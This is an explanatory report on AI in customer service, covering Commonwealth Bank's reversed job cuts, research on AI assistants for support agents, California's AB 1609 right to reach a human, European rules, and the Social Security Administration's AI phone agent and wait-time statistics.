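In August the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 roles. A spokesperson said that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to techpartner.news' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank apologised and let the workers choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing a report in the Australian Financial Review.

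Both sides' accounts of the calls could be true. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week away from staff while total calls rise by more than that, for example when rates change or an app breaks.

But even if the bank's figure is right, it looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls per job. If an agent spends 30 hours a week on calls, each of those calls would have had to take about 40 minutes, and simple queries don't usually take that long. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls are the work of about seven people. The bank may have had other grounds for the number 45, such as an expected fall in future calls, but the one statistic it gave in public doesn't support it.

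The reversal saved those jobs, but the bank kept expanding its use of AI. In July 2026 it was extending an AI agent for "connecting customers to appropriate support" beyond its retail bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Software that directs customers to support, rather than answering them itself, may leave them waiting in the wrong place. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports further redundancies, this time among technology staff, which the union called "savage".

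By November 2026, Australians expected the bank to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. A parliamentary committee was about to question the heads of the country's four biggest banks about AI and offshoring. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the four banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. Some of that work has gone overseas and some to AI, but the totals don't separate the two.

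### What remains for human staff

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank gave simple customer contacts to software. If the software works, the remaining staff get a larger proportion of difficult ones.

Suppose a call centre receives 100 calls an hour. Seventy are simple and take four minutes each, while 30 are difficult and take 12, so the staff have 640 minutes of work. If a bot takes 60 of the simple calls, staff get 60% fewer calls but still have 400 minutes of work, only 38% less. Difficult calls rise from 30% of the calls they handle to 75%. If a manager then cuts staff by 60%, those who remain will be badly overloaded. The average call will also get longer, which can look like declining performance.

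If the angry and frightened callers are mostly among the difficult 30, agents also lose the easy calls that gave them a short rest between upsetting ones. Hochschild's concern about workers who manage their feelings all day would then apply more strongly to these jobs than to the old ones. This is a prediction from the sorting rule, though. Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's figures cover the number of contacts, not how distressing they were. A good bot might also prevent some anger by fixing problems before they drag on.

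*Digital emotional labor* found that staff's emotions are more subdued in text than in traditional service, so a day of angry chats may be easier to bear than a day of angry phone calls. But customers may lose out, as frustrated customers on Taobao did when supervisors made less effort.

An employer that automates the simple calls should therefore base staffing on the length of the remaining calls as well as their number. It should probably also allow for recovery time.

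### AI that advises the human agent

A company can also keep people on every contact and have an AI suggest what they write. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) provides the main evidence on this. It covers 5,179 support agents and three million chats at a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, helped small-business owners in the United States with technical problems. The chats averaged 40 minutes, and agents needed to be able to deal with frustrated people.

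The assistant's developer took a GPT language model from OpenAI and trained it further on the company's past conversations, each labelled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The developer also trained it to favour replies that expressed empathy. During a chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Customers saw a suggestion only if the agent chose to send it, and agents followed 38% of suggestions on average.

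The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a difference-in-differences design, comparing how each agent's results changed on gaining access with how results changed over the same months for agents who didn't yet have it. The design matters because the agents who got the assistant were already resolving more chats before they had it. The assistant seems to increase productivity by 22% when differences between individual agents aren't taken into account. Adjusting for those differences and for experience lowers the estimate to 13.8%.

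| Measure | Average beforehand | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chats resolved per hour | 2.12 | +0.30 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.6 | +0.37 |
| Length of a chat | about 40 minutes | −3.8 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Net promoter score (customers who would recommend the agent, minus those who would not) | 79.6 | −0.13 (no meaningful change) |

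Nearly all of the gain went to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 35% more chats per hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may distract agents who are already good at the job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers, so the problem may not be limited to one company or an early model.

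The results on customers' behaviour are more relevant to emotional labour. Agents at this company regularly dealt with "swearing, verbal abuse, and 'yelling' (typing in all caps)", according to a passage of the study quoted by Sherwood News. Once agents had the assistant, customers' messages became markedly more positive in tone, especially for agents with low to lower-middle skill and experience. Customers also asked for a manager less often (25% less, according to *The source list*, an online reference guide). Fewer agents quit, especially newer ones.

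Customers who stopped asking for a manager probably had less reason to ask. The share of chats that agents resolved rose slightly, if at all, and the customers were already talking to a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret such requests as a sign that customers doubt an agent's competence, and better answers should reduce that doubt.

The study can't show why the tone improved, because the assistant suggested more sympathetic wording but also shortened the chats and found the right documents. Customers became more polite, but their ratings show they were no more likely to recommend the agent. The result fits the University of South Florida finding that customers accept empathy from a human agent but resent it from a bot, since a human agent decided whether to send the sympathetic wording that the assistant often suggested.

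This makes a better case for assisting agents than for replacing them, but a company that does both may get less from the assistant. The assistant gave no suggestions in a large minority of situations because it had too few past examples. If a bot handles the common problems, staff will get a larger share of unusual ones, where such an assistant helps least. Those staff will also need to be more skilled, and the more skilled agents gained little from the assistant. Today's models need fewer examples and would presumably give suggestions more often, but their advice on a rare and upsetting case would not necessarily be good.

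The study has limited relevance here because it covers technical support by text, where a customer whose payroll software has broken may be furious without being in danger. It also was not designed to measure employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that companies could respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by developing AI to replace them.

### Softening callers and scoring staff

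Some tools change what human agents hear rather than what they write. In 2024 the Japanese company SoftBank announced software that makes an angry caller's voice sound calmer by altering the pitch and intonation but not the words. It is meant to protect call-centre workers from abuse, a serious problem in Japan and elsewhere.

Software that softens angry callers' voices could mistake fear for anger and remove the panic that would have alerted a clerk. SoftBank left some of the anger audible so that the clerk could still tell the caller was upset. It might be safer to have the clerk switch the filter on after abuse begins, with the original voice available at any time.

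Other tools monitor the worker. In 2019 Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that agents at the insurer MetLife used software from Cogito that listened to their calls. It displayed a heart to prompt the agent to show more empathy and a coffee cup when the agent sounded tired. Supervisors could review a tally of these prompts, and the software alerted them if an agent minimised its window. Airlines used to enforce feeling rules through training and occasional inspections, but a program like this can check every minute of every call. It also rewards agents for speech it classifies as empathetic, which callers may not find empathetic.

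Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission says that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger. It may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results don't reach the people who manage staff and can't affect promotion or the working relationship. A version of the MetLife system with a dashboard for supervisors would be hard to fit within those conditions.

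The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a way of typing. The ban doesn't cover software that scores the wording of an agent's messages for warmth, so an employer in Europe can still grade every chat for empathy, though it can't do the same with phone calls.

Callers get less protection than staff. Under the Commission's guidelines, the workplace ban doesn't stop a call centre from tracking its customers' anger or impatience by voice, for example to help employees cope with them. The Act does require organisations to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them. A caller may learn from this notice that software is checking their voice for anger, but not whether detecting their anger will get them to a person sooner.

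## The right to reach a human: California's AB 1609 and similar rules

California's *Right to Human Customer Service Act*, or AB 1609, became law on 28 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, customers of large companies in California can ask for a person, and the company has to try to provide one. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, he promised "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text (Chapter 733, Statutes of 2026) and the earlier, stricter drafts.

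### Companies, chatbots and exemptions

The act covers any business with more than $500 million a year in gross US revenue that sells goods and services to people whose account address is in California. The act applies whether or not the business uses a chatbot, so the rules on reaching a person also cover ordinary phone queues. Only paid services count, and the definition excludes those that also offer a free option.

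The act defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and handles service or support for the sale or delivery of goods and services. This definition covers today's language-model agents but probably not recorded menus. A company may not represent its chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person is still likely to be misled, the company must clearly disclose, in the same medium, that the chatbot is artificial. A company therefore couldn't copy the workplace-anger experiment, in which a bot posed as a human expert called Emily Carter. The European Union's AI Act has a similar disclosure rule, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

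Several kinds of service are exempt:

- telephone and water services that comply with certain rules of the state's utilities commission
- hospitals, when they communicate about care, appointments, billing or insurance
- consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit files
- lines reserved for employees or for dealings between organisations

Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. The act does not cover public agencies such as Social Security because they are not private businesses.

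### One complaint, minute by minute

Suppose a woman in Fresno paid a large furniture chain $1,400 for a bed that arrived broken. The company collected the bed three weeks ago but hasn't refunded her, and her bank account is now overdrawn. She opens the company's chat on a Monday in January 2027, during its customer-service hours.

| Time | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | A chatbot called Jamie greets her | Disclose that Jamie is artificial if she is likely to be misled, and give her a simple way to ask for a person |
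| 2:04 pm | She writes in capitals that nobody is listening | Nothing more |
| 2:09 pm | She types "agent" | Make a good-faith effort to connect her by 2:24, or to give her a specific appointment within one business day |
| 2:24 pm | A human agent joins | Make a good-faith effort to keep every later wait to 15 minutes or less |
| 2:30 pm | The agent puts her in a queue for the refunds team | Apply the same 15-minute limit, and try to keep all her waiting to one hour in total |

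The act requires the company to provide "one of the following" and doesn't give the customer the choice, so the company can offer an appointment instead of the immediate connection at 2:09. A company could apparently offer everyone an appointment and never connect anybody within 15 minutes. If the customer asks late on a Friday and the service desk closes at weekends, her appointment can be on Monday.

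The person who joins at 2:24 can be an employee, a contractor or another representative. The act does not require that person to have authority to issue the refund, or to have read what she told the chatbot. She may have to explain everything again, so the handover is not necessarily a warm one. It is also unclear whether the first 15 minutes count towards the one-hour total.

If she writes at 11 pm instead, the company can leave her with the chatbot, because the duty to offer a route to a person applies only during regular business hours. Under the act, these include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is 50 or 56 of the week's 168 hours, so she may have no right to reach a person for about two-thirds of the week. The 15-minute deadline also doesn't apply if she complains by email, web form or voicemail.

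If 2:24 passes and nobody has contacted her or offered an appointment, the company hasn't necessarily broken the law. It meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to comply with the law. Emergencies, power shutoffs, telecoms failures and other events beyond its control can also excuse it.

She can't sue under AB 1609 because only a public prosecutor can enforce it, but she can still use other laws to pursue her $1,400. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each one after that, but the act doesn't specify whether each late connection is a separate violation. For 1,000 late connections, the company could owe up to $9,995,000 if each counts separately, or up to $5,000 if a court treats them all as one violation.

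### A request starts the clock

The customer in Fresno was already furious at 2:04, but the company's duty to connect her to a person began only at 2:09, when she typed "agent". The act gives no additional rights to a customer who is crying, recently bereaved or afraid of losing her home, and the company doesn't have to provide a person unless she asks for one.

Requiring a transfer to a human when the customer requests one has advantages. A request is easy to record, no software has to judge the customer's emotions, and customers gain nothing by faking rage. But the rule relies on people knowing that they can ask and being able to do so, and a caller who apologises for being a nuisance may never ask.

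The appointment option is a more serious problem for people in urgent trouble. The act would cover the frightened caller whose electricity will be cut off tomorrow if she lived in California and her supplier were large enough, since it doesn't exempt electricity companies as such. Suppose she calls at 4 pm on Tuesday and her electricity will be cut off at 9 am on Wednesday. The company can comply with AB 1609 by offering her an appointment at 3 pm on Wednesday, six hours after the cutoff. Other rules on disconnection may protect her, and the act leaves them in place.

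A legislature could keep the request rule and also require the chatbot to offer a person immediately in a few situations, such as when a customer faces disconnection within two days. California already has a separate law on how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users, but AB 1609 contains no crisis protocol.

### From five minutes to fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026 as a statement of intent. It proposed a five-minute limit and would have required companies to track their own compliance. The first detailed version, which appeared in March, omitted the tracking requirement.

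| Version | Deadline for reaching a person | Appointment instead | Longest single hold, and total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 5 minutes | No | 5 minutes, 10 minutes in total |
| 14 April | 15 minutes, good-faith effort | At a later time, if the customer chose it | 15 minutes, one hour in total |
| 10 June | 15 minutes, good-faith effort | At the company's option, normally within an hour | 15 minutes, one hour in total |
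| 25 June and final | 15 minutes, good-faith effort | Within one business day | 15 minutes, one hour in total |

The best-known change is from five minutes to fifteen, but the changes to the appointment matter at least as much. In April, the customer could choose whether to wait or book a time, and whether to use text, email or phone. By the end of June, the company could make the customer wait until the next business day.

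In August legislators replaced a requirement that the route to a human be "clear and conspicuous" with one that it be "simple". A company complies if customers can get through with commonly understood commands, prompts, menu choices or spoken requests. A chatbot that responds to the word "agent" would probably be enough, even if it never mentions that customers can reach a human. The change is a loss for upset customers in particular, because Huang and Dootson found that most people reacted less aggressively when a bot mentioned the human option before anything went wrong.

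The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 9 on 30 August, and the Assembly gave its final approval by 58 to 18 the next day.

### What a shorter limit costs

An invented call centre gives a rough idea of what companies gained from the longer deadline. Suppose 30 customers an hour ask for a person, and each conversation takes 12 minutes on average. That is enough work to keep six agents busy without a break. Because customers arrive at random, some have to wait even when there are more than six agents. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that nobody hangs up, gives these shares of customers who wait too long:

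| Agents on duty | More than 3 minutes | More than 5 minutes | More than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 40% | 18% |
| 8 | 22% | 16% | 3% |
| 9 | 9% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 2% | under 0.1% |

With eight agents, 3% of customers wait longer than the 15-minute limit. To hold that share to 3% under a five-minute limit, a company would need ten agents, or 25% more staff. The five-minute version would have been expensive, but a company with half a billion dollars in revenue could have afforded it.

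Customers may not be patient enough for the longer limit. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis for legislators, cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers. Of these, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than use an AI assistant right away. But only 16% of that group, about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. People may behave differently when $1,400 is at stake, but if the survey is even roughly right, many customers will give up before a compliant company answers.

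### The unions' case

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that chatbots trap people in repetitive loops with scripted responses, and that failing to reach help can endanger their health, employment and ability to meet basic needs. It also warned that AI could displace workers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) that loops do the most harm when the matter is urgent or sensitive, such as a disputed debt or healthcare. The committee cited an Ipsos paper in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem.

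That figure is a reason to provide a way out of the chatbot, but it is not a reliable measure of how often current AI agents fail. The paper dates from 2024 or 2025, and people remember chatbots that wasted their time better than ones that handled a simple request.

The final act doesn't fit the unions' argument very well. A wider coalition of unions gave the difficulty of reaching a pharmacist or health professional as an example of the danger, but the act exempts hospitals, and pharmacies have their own rule. The act may preserve some customer-service jobs, but not necessarily in California, because the human agent can be a contractor anywhere. Two US senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would have gone further by letting customers insist on a call centre in the United States.

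### The objections and how well they hold up

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition on behalf of banks, insurers, debt collectors, technology companies and others. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that short deadlines would rush human agents, causing errors and stress and putting customers' data at risk. It also objected that the bill would force online companies to offer phone support. The legislature gave way on much of this. The final act doesn't require companies to open a phone line, and the Assembly committee said the good-faith standard significantly reduced the burden of compliance.

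Writing again in June, CalChamber (2026) argued that rigid limits could push staff to put speed before care and reduce empathy. The limits apply only to waiting time, so a company with enough staff doesn't have to rush conversations, but one that won't hire more people may well tell its agents to finish calls faster. The worry is reasonable, because even without a legal deadline, supervisors on Taobao already put less effort into frustrated customers' chats.

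CalChamber also said the deadlines would make triage harder, because companies need to answer urgent and safety-related contacts before routine ones. Ten days after the letter, legislators extended the appointment option to one business day, which largely answers this objection. A company can now connect the woman with the disconnection notice immediately and book someone who wants a copy of an invoice for the next business day. But the act doesn't require the company to put her first, and it would also comply if it booked everyone for the next business day.

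The coalition failed to get an amendment that would have applied the duty only if the chatbot couldn't resolve the problem. This would have let companies make customers try the bot first. Under the final text, an angry customer can type "agent" in her first message and start the time limit for reaching a human. The legislature was probably right to refuse the amendment, since Taobao's supervisors kept up their effort better when they stepped in early.

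The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, commented on the five-minute version in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). Its main points were that fixed limits ignore ordinary swings in demand, that companies would not have to log their response times, and that a better law would focus on whether customers get their problems solved.

The amendments mostly deal with swings in demand. If 60 people an hour ask for a person at the hypothetical call centre, instead of 30, eight agents can serve only 40. After an hour, 20 people are waiting, and the last of them faces another half-hour. The company can give those people appointments, or argue that its staffing was commercially reasonable.

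The point about logs has become stronger since March. The version the Reason Foundation criticised required companies to keep a process for complaints about not reaching a human, but legislators deleted that requirement in April. Call-centre software usually records waiting times anyway, so a prosecutor who opens an investigation can probably get the data, but it is hard to know which company to investigate. An annual report of waiting times, including the number of people who gave up, would be a cheap remedy.

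If a standard is based on solving problems rather than on minutes, someone has to decide what counts as solved. Intercom charges for an "assumed resolution" when a customer doesn't reply for 24 hours. If companies could use a definition like that to show compliance, customers who gave up would improve the companies' results. A time limit is cruder, but customers can check for themselves whether a company has met it.

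### New York City's proposal

New York City proposed its own rules in autumn 2026. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) reports that businesses would have to offer a simple way to reach a human and ensure that their automated service gives relevant, responsive help. The second duty goes beyond California's rules. It would apply before anyone asks for a person, so it could help a customer who keeps describing an emergency and getting irrelevant options. But prosecutors would find it harder to prove that help was irrelevant than that a customer waited 40 minutes. Klestoff, a lawyer, expects laws like these to reduce the savings from automation without ending companies' interest in it.

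### The European right to human assistance

In July 2026 an Irish radio station reported a new EU right to talk to a human, which applies only to people buying financial products. Hosford and Burne (2026) stated this limit correctly in *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human*. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, wrote that "shoppers" would soon have the right, which made it sound like a European version of AB 1609.

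It comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online loans. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), the directive entered into force on 18 December 2023, and member states had to write it into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026. Ireland was late. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) reports that the finance minister signed the Irish regulations on 3 July, which explains the news that day.

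Under the directive, a consumer dealing with a chatbot or automated adviser can request a human before signing a contract. The European Parliament says the aim is to help people understand how the contract will affect their finances. William Fry's *EU Distance Marketing Directive transposed into Irish law* adds that the right continues after signing only "in justified cases", and that the help must be in the same language as the information the consumer received beforehand. The directive sets no limit in minutes.

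Someone considering a loan therefore has a clearer right to reach a person than someone who took one out last year and can't make the repayments. The second customer is more likely to be frightened, but she would have to argue that hers is a justified case, which it surely should be. The Fresno customer's refund would not qualify at all. As of June 2025, EU consumers had no cross-sector right to human contact, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

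Spain has gone further on its own. Its December 2025 customer service law, Law 10/2025, applies to companies with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover, and to suppliers of basic services such as water and energy. These companies can't rely on automated systems alone, and customers can ask for a person. They must also answer 95% of phone requests to speak to a person in under three minutes on average. Companies had a year to adapt, so the rules take full effect only days before California's.

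The invented call centre needs ten agents to meet Spain's requirement of answering 95% of customers within three minutes, but only eight to meet California's limit almost every time. Inspectors can also check whether a company met Spain's percentage, whereas under AB 1609 they must judge whether its efforts were reasonable. But Spain's law still allows 5% of customers to wait much longer, and they could include the most desperate.

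### Bank customers in the United States and Britain

Banks receive many of the calls from people who are both angry and frightened, because a disputed payment may have emptied the caller's account. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and described customers stuck in repetitive exchanges without reaching a person. It also warned that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is disputing a transaction. That mistake can be serious, because a dispute can give the customer legal rights and the bank a deadline for investigating.

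The 2023 publication was research and created no new duties. In October of that year, the bureau said in an advisory opinion that a large bank's chatbot could be an unreasonable obstacle to getting account information if it didn't understand customers' requests. The bureau withdrew that opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It also planned in 2024 to write a rule on reaching a human, but never issued one. The laws on disputed payments still apply even if a bank's chatbot doesn't recognize a dispute, but the bureau no longer offers much guidance on when a bank must provide a person.

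The *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if the firm doesn't take appropriate care. These circumstances include poor health, events such as bereavement or losing a job, little capacity to withstand financial or emotional shocks, and low confidence with money. Under the guidance, firms should train frontline staff to recognise signs of vulnerability and make it easy for customers to disclose what they need. Since July 2023 the regulator's Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

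If a grieving customer writes politely to a British bank's chatbot about her late husband's account, the bank therefore has a reason to treat her differently, even if she never asks for a human. AB 1609 would not help her until she asked for one. But the British guidance sets no deadline, and it was written for firms whose frontline staff were mostly people. If a chatbot receives her message first, it has to recognise that she may need different treatment, and a trained employee can help her only if the chatbot passes her on.

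## Social Security's phone agent and other AI in benefits and tax offices

California's AB 1609 doesn't cover the US Social Security Administration (SSA), although few organisations have callers with more at stake. The agency pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 74 million people. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, more than a third of recipients in one survey said they couldn't afford necessities such as food, clothing or housing without the money.

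In April 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) put a conversational AI agent at the front of its national phone line. It opens by asking "How can I help you today?", and callers can try to get past it by saying "agent", according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, a 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that the agent answers 74 frequently asked questions. Other automated services on the line let callers check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card.

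The agent probably picks from prewritten answers. Kathleen Romig, a former agency official, told KFF Health News that a former executive had described the answers as canned and not adjusted to the caller's situation. Such an agent is unlikely to invent a policy, as Cursor's did, but it has no useful answer for a caller whose question isn't on the list.

Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first. In her view, the Trump administration chose to "go fast and fix it later". She has an interest in that version of events, and the agency didn't answer KFF Health News' questions.

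### From the first question to the callback

A man whose disability payment hasn't arrived can call Social Security's national number and tell the AI agent what is wrong. If he says "agent", he joins a queue for an employee. Employees answer only on weekdays from 8 am to 7 pm, so outside those hours he has only the automated services.

When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers him a callback but doesn't tell him how long he'll wait for it. It tries his number three times. If employees haven't got to him by the end of the day, the agency cancels his request.

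Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, had closed her old bank account, and her Social Security payments had paused. She asked for a callback in 2025 and says it never came. The agency's website locked her out, and the field office in Anchorage was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. She got the problem fixed only after a US senator's office intervened, AARP reports.

### How an hour's wait became seven minutes

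The audit began because Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures. In June 2025 her staff made test calls and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes to reach an employee without a callback, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The agency's headline figure for that month was 13.3 minutes.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the published figures from the phone system's data and found them accurate. But it also obtained two averages that the agency had stopped publishing.

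| Month | Headline figure ("average speed of answer") | Callers who stayed on hold | Callers who took a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The headline figure is lower than the other two because the agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. If 37 of every 100 people who reached an employee in September 2025 held for 19 minutes and the other 63 took a callback, the agency's formula gives 37 × 19 ÷ 100, or about 7 minutes. The 63 who took a callback waited about 62 minutes each, and including their time raises the average to 46 minutes. The split of 37 to 63 is an estimate that fits the published averages. In the fiscal year from October 2024 to September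 2025, 72% of the people who reached an employee did so through a callback.

Under this formula, the headline figure can also improve while callers wait longer. If 80 of the 100 had taken callbacks, with the same waits as before, the headline figure would have fallen to under 4 minutes and the true average would have risen to 53 minutes.

A callback is easier to bear than an hour on hold, and some advocates who deal with the agency welcomed the option. But a frightened person still has to wait near the phone without knowing when the call will come.

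Waits aren't counted for people who never got through. The agency received 93.5 million calls in fiscal 2025 and served 67.8 million, so more than 25 million ended without service. Callers hung up while on hold, missed their callbacks, had their callbacks cancelled or found every line busy. In March 2025, the worst month, 29% of attempts to reach an employee got a busy message. Callers who hung up while on hold had waited an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month. One person may account for several of these calls.

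### What "handled by automation" means

The audit overstates the growth of automation when it reports a rise from about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses rather than calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office counted as two calls. The 2024 figure is also doubtful, because a table that the Social Security Administration sent to Congress in 2026 shows far more automated calls in 2024 than the audit does.

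| Period | Automated calls per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 0.3 million | Audit |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | 1.0 million | Agency's table |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 3.5 million | Agency's table, before it corrected the count |
| May to September 2025 | 2.0 million | Audit's total for the year, minus the line above |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 1.9 million | Agency's table |

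By the agency's own figures, automation roughly doubled in two years. The highest numbers come mostly from before the agency began using the AI agent, so the agent can't have produced them.

A bigger problem is how the agency counts handled calls. It counts callers as served if automation dealt with them and they never reached an employee. It counts them as abandoning the automated system only if they hang up without giving any response or completing a task. A caller who asks about an overpayment, hears an answer about something else and hangs up would therefore apparently count as served. The measure is a containment rate, and it has the same weakness as Intercom's "assumed resolutions".

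A survey could show how often this happens, but the agency offers its post-call survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. Of those who answered, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The survey left out the nearly 35 million callers who, by the agency's count, got only automation. They can leave feedback through the agency's website, but people who phone because they can't use the website are unlikely to do that. The agency could ask every caller one question before the call ends, and publish how many of those who got only automation call again within a week.

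It is also hard to tell how much the AI agent shortened the queue. The headline wait fell from 16.7 minutes in April 2025 to 11.6 in May, just after the launch, but the number of callers served also fell, by 22%. The wait rose to 13.3 minutes in June, then fell to 7.5 in July, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line. Those employees can't serve visitors in their own offices on the same day, and the auditors didn't examine what happened in those offices.

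### What testers and advocates found

AARP called the line about 25 times in autumn 2025. On some calls the agent couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for poor people who are old or disabled. When a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the agent recommended the website in general terms and invited the caller to hang up if finished. It recommended the website again when the tester repeated the question. AARP acknowledges that the test wasn't scientific, and 25 calls are too few to show how common these failures are.

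John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called the agency on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. The bot gave him canned answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He told KFF Health News that he reached a person only when the bot "glitched or whatever".

Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, described a client who wanted to know whether the agency had processed a request about an overpayment. The bot responded with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. It disconnected other clients after classifying their questions as answered. Many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask. A good benefits clerk does this emotional work, and a list of 74 answers can't replace it. But Dama also says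 that the bot has improved dramatically since its launch, so the worst of these stories may be out of date.

The most systematic evidence comes from *In the last year, it’s gotten a lot worse*, by Savin, Freitag and Borus, who interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists between July and September 2025 at 32 organisations that help people claim disability benefits. All of them reported trouble with the new phone system. By then the AI was also answering calls to local field offices, and it often misunderstood what callers wanted. After a few weeks, many of the advocates had learned which keyword to repeat to reach a person, and one called the system "pretty manageable" for that reason. A claimant who calls twice a year in a panic hasn't had that practice. Savin and colleagues recommend letting callers bypass the AI, particularly those with communication disabilities.

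Reaching a person often didn't solve the caller's problem. The phone system sent calls to less busy field offices, where staff could see only part of the case. "They just can't help you," said a benefits specialist in the Seattle region. The agency has since changed its software so that any office should be able to work on any claim.

That doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. In May 2026 the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, a professional association, surveyed 187 people who represent claimants. In the resulting report, *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), more than 70% said they couldn't resolve a client's issue within two contacts. Several complained that calls still went to offices that couldn't help, and one in Vermont said that waits might be shorter but callers weren't getting help once they got through.

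Advocates see the hardest cases, since people with simple questions don't need a lawyer. So their evidence is a poor guide to the average caller, and it is compatible with the 87% in the agency's survey. But a person whose payments have stopped, or who has received a demand for thousands of dollars, probably has more in common with the advocates' clients than with someone ordering a Medicare card.

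### The agency's reply and its 2026 figures

The Social Security Administration treated the audit as a vindication. Its *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* quotes the finding that the agency's metrics were accurate, then says that the "average wait time" fell from 30 minutes to 7. But the auditors had confirmed a speed-of-answer figure, which is a different measure. Warren told Nextgov that Commissioner Frank Bisignano had lied about the waits. It is fairer to say that the agency calculated the figure correctly but gave it a misleading name.

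Bisignano had told lawmakers that the longer wait figures were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That could well happen, but people can't plan around a wait they don't know about, and the agency could have published the figures with advice on the quietest times to call.

The headline wait time has kept falling, averaging 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026 compared with 28 in fiscal 2024, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Callers hadn't gotten a busy signal for six months, and the agency said call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls.

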